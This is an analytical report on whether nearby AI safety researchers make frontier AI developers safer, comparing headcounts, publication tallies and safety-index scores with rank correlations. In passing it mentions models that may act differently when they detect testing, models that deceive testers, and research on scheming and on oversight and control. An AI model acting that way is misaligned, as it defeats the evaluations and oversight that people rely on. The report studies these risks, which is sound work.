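# Does having safety researchers close by make frontier AI development safer in practice?

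## What would it mean for nearby safety researchers to make development safer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Only a handful of companies do this, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also train large models, though some are well behind.

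AI safety research is technical work on preventing serious harm from such models. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside the model) and testing for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. A safety researcher does this work as their main job. "Safety staff" also includes policy employees, engineers who build safeguards, and the trust-and-safety teams who deal with abuse by users. The field is small, with roughly 600 full-time technical workers worldwide according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

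Some companies and cities have many safety researchers and others have almost none. Whether the places with many develop AI more safely depends a good deal on what counts as "near" and "safer".

### From training to release

A developer's own staff often use a new model for coding and research before its public release, which is called internal deployment. A model can cause harm inside the company too, so a safety check done only before public release may come late. Meanwhile, testers look for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour, and at release the developer normally publishes a system card that reports the tests and the known risks.

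Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy that sets which safeguards are required for which capabilities. For example, if a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the framework might require stronger filters and tighter model security. Some frameworks have contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready.

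### Four forms of proximity

Safety researchers can be close to AI development in four ways:

- They work in the same city, or at least the same metropolitan area, as the developer.
- They work for the same company.
- They move in the same social circle as the people building the models. They share seminars, friends, former employers and perhaps housemates.
- They have a say in decisions, meaning that their judgement can change what the company trains or releases, and when.

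These are separate things, as xAI shows. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is now the AI unit of SpaceX and that Musk plans to rename it SpaceXSI. Few companies are physically closer to safety research. In 2024 it moved into OpenAI's original office in San Francisco, according to Business Insider. By October 2025 it had its headquarters in Palo Alto and was leasing more space across the car park, The Real Deal (2025) reported. Constellation, a research centre across the bay in Berkeley, says on the jobs site The Impact Job that its shared workspace hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations.

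Yet xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams, according to insiders who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

A company can also employ safety-minded staff without listening to them. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position, sued the company in June 2026. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, that the co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected Kim's attempts to put it in place, and that Ba fired Kim shortly before a planned presentation on safety to the company's leaders. This is one side of a lawsuit, and xAI had not responded to a request for comment when Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) appeared. If the account is right, Kim had very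 little influence despite holding a senior job.

### Four levels of outcome

"Safer" needs the same treatment. Evidence that a developer is safe comes at four levels, here from weakest to strongest.

1. Promises are the cheapest. xAI published a framework in August 2025, when its safety team would have fitted in a taxi. In it xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to little. A developer can also take a promise back. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert grading of nine AI companies.

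2. Practices are what a developer does to find and limit risk: which tests it runs, who runs them, how long they get. These cost time and money, so they say more than promises. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted. The trouble with practices is that outsiders learn about most of them from the company itself, and that a developer can run a test and then ignore the result.

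3. Model behaviour is easier to check independently. Anyone with access can put the same requests to every company's model and count how often each one helps with something harmful or misleads the user. But a test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

4. Incidents are actual harms or near misses. Over 11 days around New Year 2026, Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate, from the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, is in the report by Siddiqui and colleagues.

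Incidents rank highest because they are what everyone is trying to prevent, but they are hard to interpret. The number recorded depends on how many people use a product and who is looking for problems. A developer with no catastrophe on its record may have been careful or lucky, and for rare, very large harms the record so far isn't enough to tell which. The type of incident also matters. xAI's tiny safety team was responsible for preventing harms such as users building cyberweapons, whereas trust-and-safety staff more often handle sexualised images. The Grok episode is therefore good evidence of weak safety practice at xAI, but only indirect evidence of what a larger group of safety researchers would have changed.

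### How proximity could help

There are at least five routes from a nearby researcher to a safer model, and each has a step where it can fail.

- Know-how passes between people. A researcher finds a better way to test a model for hacking skill. An engineer at a developer hears about it at a talk, asks about the details that papers leave out, and runs the test on the next model. The test turns up a problem and the developer adds a safeguard. Constellation holds events that could work this way, among them a weekly seminar and a day-long workshop for industry professionals with leading safety researchers, both listed on the website of Constellation. Sharing a city or a social circle is enough for this route. Still, most safety research is public, and an engineer in Paris or Hangzhou can read it too. Closeness adds speed and detail, and it is hard to say how much those are worth.

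- Researchers write policies that a company can pick up ready-made. Drafting a safety framework from nothing takes expertise that a company may lack. If somebody has already worked out the structure, a developer under pressure from governments or customers can adapt it in weeks. Distance matters least here, since a document travels easily. Nor does the pressure have to come from researchers: in its December 2025 framework xAI (2025) stated that the document complies with California's law on frontier AI.

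- Safety staff block a release. A tester finds a dangerous capability and reports it to a body with the power to stop the launch. That body uses its power, and the company fixes the problem or shelves the model. This route needs a real say in decisions, which large safety teams do not automatically have. At OpenAI the leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute.

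- An employee raises concerns. Here no formal power is necessary. The employee tells a manager, and if that fails, the board, a regulator or a journalist, until the warning reaches someone who can act on it. At X, the social network that xAI owns, safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. They also had difficulty finding out which xAI team to contact, Siddiqui and colleagues report. There the warnings existed and the route to a decision did not.

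- Researchers threaten to leave. The threat works if they are hard to replace, or if their departure would embarrass the company, and if the leaders believe they would go. A city full of other safety jobs makes it more believable. When the threat succeeds nobody resigns, so outsiders rarely hear of it. They hear about the failures, like the insiders who were quitting in protest or going public when Axios (2026) covered them in February 2026. A count of resignations therefore tells us little about how often the threat has worked.

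Having few safety researchers limits some of these routes more than others. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate in which investment in safety roles appears negligible compared with the money going into more powerful systems. A group that small can run only a limited number of tests, but it could still stop a release if the company had given it the authority.

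### How proximity could hurt

Nearby safety researchers can also make development less safe in three ways. Their research can speed up capability progress, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. Having respected researchers around can protect a company's reputation when it does work they would not defend. And researchers can lose their independence when the company pays them and their friends work there. Safety researchers in Berkeley make a similar complaint in The Guardian's *The office block where AI ‘doomers’ gather to predict the apocalypse*, where they say they feel that very high pay and an irresponsible work culture have led some people to ignore a catastrophic risk. Researchers can help and harm safety at the same company at the same time, so an example of one does not rule out the other.

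### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a comparison group. Anthropic has many safety researchers and runs many safety tests, but that means little until we know what companies with few researchers do, or what Anthropic did when it had fewer. The test must also account for whether the hiring came before or after the harm. xAI began recruiting for its safety team after the scandal over Grok's images. Someone who compared safety staff numbers later in 2026 with that year's incidents might associate hiring safety staff with causing harm, when in this case the harm prompted the hiring.

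The test also needs to measure safety separately from the presence of safety researchers and the research they publish. Expert gradings often fail to do this. In the AI Safety Index, companies can score higher on two of the 37 indicators by publishing safety research or supporting it elsewhere, so a developer that hires researchers can raise its grade even if they change nothing about its models.

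Then there are confounders, third factors that could produce both the researchers and the good results. Four deserve most attention:

- Company size. Rich companies can afford more of everything, including safety researchers and thorough testing. The gaps are wide: China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI found.

- Founders' values. Founders who worry about AI risk may hire safety researchers and also insist on careful releases. The researchers would then be a sign of the company's caution and not its source. What founders say is a poor measure of this, however. Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI.

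- Model capability. A developer with a stronger model has more dangers to test for and more reason to employ people who can do it. Its model can also do more damage. Capability could therefore make a well-staffed company look better on practices and worse on incidents.

- Public scrutiny. Famous companies face more journalists, regulators and graders. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to create reputational pressure, so some of the improvement it records may be a response to being graded.

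Government pressure will soon make the comparison even harder. In December 2026 a White House task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and set a deadline for external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under a voluntary accord with no penalties, each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Once all six have such a team, we will learn very little from the fact that a company has one.

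### Why nine companies are too few

Suppose someone ranks the nine companies in the Index by number of safety researchers and again by safety of practice. A rank correlation measures how closely the two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The usual formula, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. For nine companies this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/120.

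A single company can change the correlation a lot. If two orderings are identical and the company at the bottom of one moves to the top while the rest stay in order, its d is 8 and each of the other eight companies has a d of 1. Σd² is then 64 + 8 = 72, and the correlation drops from 1 to 0.4. A high correlation can also arise by chance. With nine companies and no real relationship, a correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction occurs about one time in twenty. If the observed correlation is 0.7, the standard approximate 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 0.93, so the two orderings could be almost unrelated or nearly the same.

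A very high correlation could still be distinguished from chance, but it would not rule out the confounders. Adjusting for all four in an ordinary regression means estimating six numbers (a baseline, the effect of staffing and four other effects) from nine data points. The companies are also not independent, since they hire each other's staff, copy each other's policies and answer to some of the same laws. A researcher can't collect a much bigger sample, because there are hardly any other frontier developers.

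Comparisons between companies can therefore show whether a pattern exists and roughly how strong it is. Better evidence of causation comes from a change within one company over time, or from a single decision with a good record of who objected, what they asked for and what the company then did. These cases are also biased, because companies publicise the warnings they heeded, former employees publicise the ones that did not lead to action, and many decisions never become public.

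## How many safety researchers does each developer have?

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many safety researchers each one has, and published estimates for OpenAI alone range from 15 to about 200. Most developers don't disclose the number, so outsiders have counted people, job adverts and research papers. These counts agree on which companies have very few safety researchers, but not on which has the most.

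### Counting people

The 2025 field survey behind the worldwide figure of roughly 600 technical workers also has estimates for individual organisations. Its author estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time technical safety workers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. The survey doesn't list xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers, but they may still have some. One reader complained that the list left out many Chinese research groups.

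These estimates are rougher than they look. The author found organisations with an AI search tool and then visited their websites. One approach for the large developers was to estimate the number of full-time researchers from their research agendas and publications. The count includes only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. When a reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the author agreed that they could be too low, because both companies had been growing fast and may have many employees who work on safety some of the time.

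The survey's counts are probably too low. It put the number of researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10, but a researcher there counted about 18. At Google DeepMind, a member of the safety team said in 2024 that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, excluding people working on present-day safety or on making models harder to trick. The team had grown by more than a third in each of the previous two years. Starting from 30, another year of growth at that rate would give about 41.

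In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much larger count. The figures here are second-hand, from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short anonymous summary of the column. It reports about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson did not disclose the counting method or the definition of a safety role.

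If the OpenAI and xAI figures belong to the same tally, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, which is fewer than OpenAI would have alone. In the field survey, OpenAI has 15 and the other two have 70 combined. A looser definition should raise every company's number, but it is strange that OpenAI's rises thirteenfold while the others' combined number rises only about two and a half times. Either OpenAI has unusually many people in jobs that only the looser definition covers, or at least one of the counts is badly wrong.

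Insiders told Siddiqui and colleagues that "dozens" of people at OpenAI work on teams focused on major harms. This figure falls between the others for OpenAI, but it excludes other safety work.

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey and asked, among other things, for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety research team, with each person counted once. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes.

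| Company | 2025 field survey | Press figures | Answer to the Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | no separate figure | teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | no separate figure | no number |
| OpenAI | 15 | "dozens"; about 200 | teams, no number |
| Meta | 5 | none | teams, no number |
| Z.ai | not in the list | none | 10+ |
| xAI | not in the list | 2 or 3 | did not reply |
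| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | not in the list | none | did not reply |

### Who counts as a safety researcher?

OpenAI has 15 safety workers if a count covers only safety researchers, and 200 if it covers the wider safety staff. The field survey counts policy separately and lists another 10 people at OpenAI under governance, but adding them brings the total only to 25. Most of the gap must therefore come from engineers who build filters and monitoring, staff who handle abuse, researchers whose work the survey's author could not see, and perhaps some hiring between 2025 and March 2026.

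OpenAI's description of its safety work suggests that 15 is too few. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute, it listed two main groups, Safety Systems and Alignment, and eight subteams and projects. These include interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations, oversight and control, and work on "anti-scheming" (stopping models from secretly pursuing aims of their own). Fifteen people would be fewer than two per subteam or project. This isn't proof, because people can work on more than one project. But a number between 15 and 200 seems much more likely than either end.

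The kind of harm that staff work on matters as well as the kind of job they do. The Institute asked companies to separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Z.ai said its "10+" people work on immediate product safety by preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), building safety classifiers and running an online safety controller. This work may be very useful to Z.ai's users, but counting these people alongside Anthropic's interpretability researchers would overstate what Z.ai can find out about its models.

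xAI's recruitment after the Grok image scandal raises the same problem. One of the new safety-focused technical jobs was to build models that detect "abuse, spam, and child safety" violations, Siddiqui and colleagues report. An employer could fairly call this person safety staff, and Olson might well have counted them, but the field survey's author probably would not. Nor is the boundary clear within a single company. In Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a directory page on the company's safety work, the list of safety teams has interpretability and AI control next to a mitigations team whose tasks include banning accounts.

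Some people do safety work without belonging to a safety team. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who belong to Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, describe how such work spread at the company in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Two years earlier, their team did much of the work on the company's safety framework. By July 2026, a "huge number of teams across Google" shared it. The safety team was also working more closely with the Gemini developers to get its alignment methods into released models. Counting only the safety team would miss most of this growth, while counting everyone who contributes would include engineers who spend most of their week on something else.

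Whether to use a narrow or a broad count depends on the question. Few people can detect a model that deceives its testers, so a narrow count is better for judging whether a developer has that ability. A broad count is better for judging whether the developer can stop users from making illegal images. The narrow count is the relevant one for judging whether safety researchers make a difference, but it also has the worst data.

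The choice of count also changes the estimated share of the field that works at AI developers. The field survey counted 620 technical safety workers active at the time, of whom 90, or about one in seven, worked at the four developers. Using Olson's 373 instead of the survey's figures for the companies Olson covered raises the developers' share to about two in five. That is probably an overestimate, because the 373 may include people who don't do research.

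### Job adverts and computing power

Job adverts show where a company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026 by type of work. Research of all kinds made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, after sharp increases over the previous year.

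Denain and Hutcheson do not separate safety research from other research, but all research vacancies together made up only 7% of OpenAI's openings. Some safety jobs may be listed in other categories, such as engineering. A single advert can also lead to ten hires or none, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many people will be hired. They do suggest that safety researchers could become a smaller share of both companies while growing in number. Mentat reports that OpenAI was planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026, in which case it would have to nearly double its safety staff to keep the same proportion.

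Computing power would be a useful check on headcount, because a large team that can't run experiments on the best models won't learn much about them. It will matter more as AI systems take over parts of the research, and OpenAI already lists "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects. The public information is vague, though. In a hiring post for its safety team, Google DeepMind mentions "substantial amounts of compute" without giving a share, and says the team's biggest shortage by far is people. Both claims help attract applicants, but if they are accurate, headcount was the better measure of what that team could do at the time.

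### Counting publications

Papers are easier to count than people. The Future of Life Institute has a tally of each company's technical safety publications from 2023 to the end of May 2026:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
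| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tally covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It includes interpretability, dangerous-capability tests, methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the problem). Code and datasets can also count, though they nearly always come with a paper. The tally excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations, and the documents that accompany model releases.

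Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list up to July 2025. The Institute's staff then extended it and added xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies. Because two sets of people decided what was relevant, a small change between 2025 and 2026 could reflect differences in their judgement more than in the companies' output.

Three companies produced 114 of the 127 publications, or 90%. The gap between them and everyone else is much too large for a few disputed papers to close. The order among the three is less clear, because Google DeepMind published the most in 2023, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic since then.

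The publication totals put Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in the same order as the field survey's headcounts, a rank correlation of 1. This agreement adds little to what the publication count already showed, because the survey used publications to estimate staff numbers, so a company that published more would tend to get a higher headcount.

Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the part of 2024 before it reported the figures. Over the same period, its publications fell from 13 a year to 11, and then to 9 in 2025. One likely reason is that some useful work never becomes a paper. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their team's work on developing safeguards is unpublished, as are its recent experiments on debate, a method in which AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can evaluate them. They also report advising more than 70 outside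 pieces of research in two years, compared with the 40 publications in the Institute's tally for more than three years.

Companies can also discourage publication. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Kokotajlo also said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In the tally, OpenAI's safety publications rose from 2 to 12 in the same year. That doesn't contradict Kokotajlo, since the missing papers could have been the most critical ones, which can't be determined from a simple count.

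A developer with no safety publications may still have safety staff. Z.ai has at least ten people on safety and no publications, which would make sense if they work on its products. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Outside researchers can use these to study the models in depth, so the companies contribute something to safety research even when they publish none, though they may not learn anything from the outside work.

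### The share of research that is about safety

A raw count of safety publications favours companies that publish a lot on every subject. In January 2026 an analyst instead estimated the share of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's published work that was about safety. The analysis covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

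The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The analyst concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it equal to OpenAI. However, the uncertainty was large, and the three companies' 90% intervals overlapped or nearly overlapped.

Readers raised three objections:

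- The Anthropic data left out a second site, its alignment blog, where many of its safety posts appear and nowhere else. One reader used Claude to list 15 examples. A few were announcements or demos, but 15 is a lot next to a dataset of 86. If more of Anthropic's safety posts went to the second site over time, the share on the main site would fall without any change in the research. The analyst accepted the point and planned a new version.

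- Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work that has nothing to do with its Gemini models. This lowers its safety share compared with companies that do little else but language models.

- Developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. What one would like to know is the share of all work on frontier models that goes to safety, and most of the other work is secret. A company could double its capability research without changing its published share at all.

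The last objection is the most serious, because a better sample of public documents wouldn't fix it. The first objection may be enough to explain the decline at Anthropic, though nobody has shown that it does. By the Institute's count, Anthropic's safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Both trends could be real if the company's other posts, such as those about products, increased even faster. In that case, the falling share would mostly reflect Anthropic's marketing and would be weak evidence about its safety research.

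### Which ordering holds up?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have more safety researchers than Meta, and Meta has more than xAI. All the headcounts and publication counts are consistent with this ranking. The evidence on xAI is particularly consistent. Insiders described a tiny team in 2025, the tally includes no safety publications from the company, and the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team in mid-2026.

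The order within the top three depends on the measure. Anthropic leads in the field survey and in total publications. OpenAI leads on the figures attributed to Olson and had the more favourable trend in the analysis of research shares. Google DeepMind comes second on two measures and may have the most people doing some safety work as part of another job. Anthropic is the most likely leader on the narrow definition, but its lead is too weak to support an argument.

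The middle of the ranking is no clearer. Z.ai's figure of "10+" is higher than the survey's estimate of 5 for Meta, but Meta has nine safety publications and Z.ai has none. Alibaba has four publications and no headcount figure, and it divides its safety work between the team behind its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. The only evidence for DeepSeek and Mistral is that they have no safety publications, which is a weak indication of how many safety researchers they employ. Comparing the top three with the other six makes more sense than ranking all nine. Of those six, only xAI has a staffing figure that comes from people who worked there and describes a team focused on severe harms.

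## Do developers with more safety research score better on safety practice?

They do on the AI Safety Index, the broadest scorecard there is. The three developers with the most safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also have the three highest scores, and the other six score much lower. Among those six, the link between research and score is weak. Safety research itself also counts for part of the Index score, so the two would be somewhat linked anyway.

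### How the Index works

In the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth so far, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on those tests.
- Current Harms (9): results on standard safety tests, incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): how well the published policy identifies, measures and limits risks, and who is responsible.
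- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): openness about models and risks, and the company's stance on safety laws.

The domains range from promises to incidents. Risk Assessment is the closest to safety practice because it covers tests that companies have carried out, not tests they only plan.

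The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and their own survey of the companies. They sorted it into grading sheets for seven outside experts, who were volunteers. The experts used written standards to give each company a letter grade in each domain. For example, a C for Safety Frameworks means a basic framework that outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or governance details. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every domain.

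The Institute then turned the letter grades into numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B, down to 0 for an F, with pluses and minuses in between). It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, only a C+. The top three developers average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75. The widest gap between consecutive ranks is 0.69, between Google DeepMind in third and Meta in fourth.

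### Working out the correlation

The number of safety publications is the only measure of safety research that covers all nine companies. Four companies have no safety publications, so they tie for ranks 6 to 9 and each gets the average, 7.5. In this table, d is a company's rank by publications minus its rank by score.

| Company | Index score | Place by score | Place by publications | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
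| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The d² column sums to 12, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Spearman's formula is slightly inaccurate when there are ties, but the exact calculation also gives 0.90. If publications and scores were unrelated, a correlation this high would occur about once in 840 tries.

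Most of the pattern comes from the top three companies. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.68 after allowing for ties, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in ten. The correlation depends on Meta and Alibaba, because the other four are tied at zero safety publications. Z.ai fits the pattern worst because it has published no safety research by the Institute's count, yet it scores slightly higher than Alibaba and well above the other three companies with none.

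Headcounts would be a more direct measure, but the 2025 field survey has them for only four of the nine companies. Ranked from most staff to fewest, they are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Google DeepMind change places when ranked by score, which gives a correlation of 0.8. With only four companies, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orderings match at least this well. The much larger press figure for OpenAI would put it first by staff but leave the correlation at 0.8, so this test can't distinguish between the two headcounts.

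### Does the Index count research twice?

The comparison is partly circular, because developers get credit for safety publications and support for outside research on two of the 37 indicators. The reviewers used no fixed weights, so nobody can calculate exactly how much those two indicators affect the scores.

Both indicators belong to the Existential Safety domain. Reviewers found that none of the three leaders had an explicit safety strategy. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leaders scored higher than the other developers in this domain only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers.

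The overall score is a simple average of six domains, so the whole Existential Safety domain can be removed. The published letter grades give a narrow range for each company's score in that domain, and removing those scores leaves the order almost unchanged. Only Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places. The correlation is 0.90 if they don't and 0.94 if they do. Anthropic's score rises to about 2.9, because Existential Safety was its worst domain. The three leaders would therefore still be on top without the two research indicators.

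Research staff also affect the Safety Frameworks grades. Z.ai and Alibaba have no safety framework of their own, but reviewers raised their grades a little because they have dedicated safety teams. Both got a D−, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, got an F.

Risk Assessment is a cleaner test because none of its six indicators counts publications or staff. The three leaders each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and the other four companies failed. The correlation between grades and publications is 0.87 for all nine companies and 0.50 without the top three. A correlation of 0.50 or higher among the remaining six would occur by chance one time in five. These figures are rough because letter grades hide some differences in scores. OpenAI scored highest in the domain but got the same C+ as the other two leaders, and every score below 0.7 is an F.

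The grades reflect real differences in the testing that companies describe. The highest-graded companies describe testing versions of their models that do not refuse harmful requests, which shows more of what the models can do. They also have arrangements with outside testers and pay people who report security flaws. Reviewers said xAI's tests had "gaping holes", such as no data on whether its model could do AI research. Most companies graded below xAI gave reviewers little to assess.

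Yet the leaders share three weaknesses with everyone else:

- None of the nine ran human uplift trials on the model under review. These are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.
- Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.
- The companies disclosed little about the risks of internal deployment. OpenAI was the only one to explain how outside testing fitted in, and it said that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

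More safety researchers could run the uplift trials, but they would need management's approval to open the company's results to an independent auditor or make colleagues wait for outside testers.

The Institute also relies mainly on public information, which affects scores in every domain. It acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. DeepSeek's F for Risk Assessment could mean that it runs few tests or that it keeps the results private. Companies that publish a lot of safety research probably also tend to publish test results, which would strengthen the correlation even if every company tested equally well. A high score for disclosure also doesn't show how a model will behave or resist attacks once a customer is using it, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

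### What other scorecards find

Other groups have graded some of the same companies on narrower questions. The three leaders usually do well, but not always.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had kept promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

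The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. This is consistent with a link between research and practice, but a simpler explanation is that large, prominent AI companies keep more of their promises. The study includes only four companies from the Index and none of the Index's five lowest scorers, so it can't test the gap at the bottom of the Index. One of the study's 30 questions is whether the company advances AI safety research, so this comparison, too, is slightly circular.

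*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. An earlier SaferAI rating also considered research papers and system cards. The researchers left those out this time, partly because companies publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones. Leaving them out also removes the main source of circularity in comparing companies' grades with how much safety research they publish.

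Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta followed with 21%, then Google DeepMind with 20%, and xAI scored 16%. For the five companies also in the Index, the correlation between these scores and publications is 0.7. A correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in nine.

Google DeepMind is the exception, with more than four times as many safety publications as Meta but a slightly lower score. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments to risk modeling and to monitoring its systems after release, while Google DeepMind more often used phrases that leave it free to decide later. They contrast their result with AI Lab Watch, which scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, and note that other scorecards also count factors such as research output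 and system cards. Google DeepMind's usual lead over Meta therefore depends partly on what graders count.

xAI, with two or three safety researchers, produced a framework that scored only four points lower than that of Google DeepMind, which has dozens. A small team can borrow from published frameworks, but following one is harder. xAI broke a commitment to share its test results when it released Grok 4 without a system card. In the Winter 2025 edition of the Index, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute pointed to the same gap between frameworks and practice across the industry.

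These framework scores may be out of date. They cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published new versions in 2026. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so the order may have changed. The scores are also not fully independent of the Index, which uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain. The Index's own reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C− in that domain.

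The last of these scorecards measures openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, from the data and electricity used in training to the model's risks and the number of people who use it. IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ranked in the middle, and xAI tied for last with 14 points.

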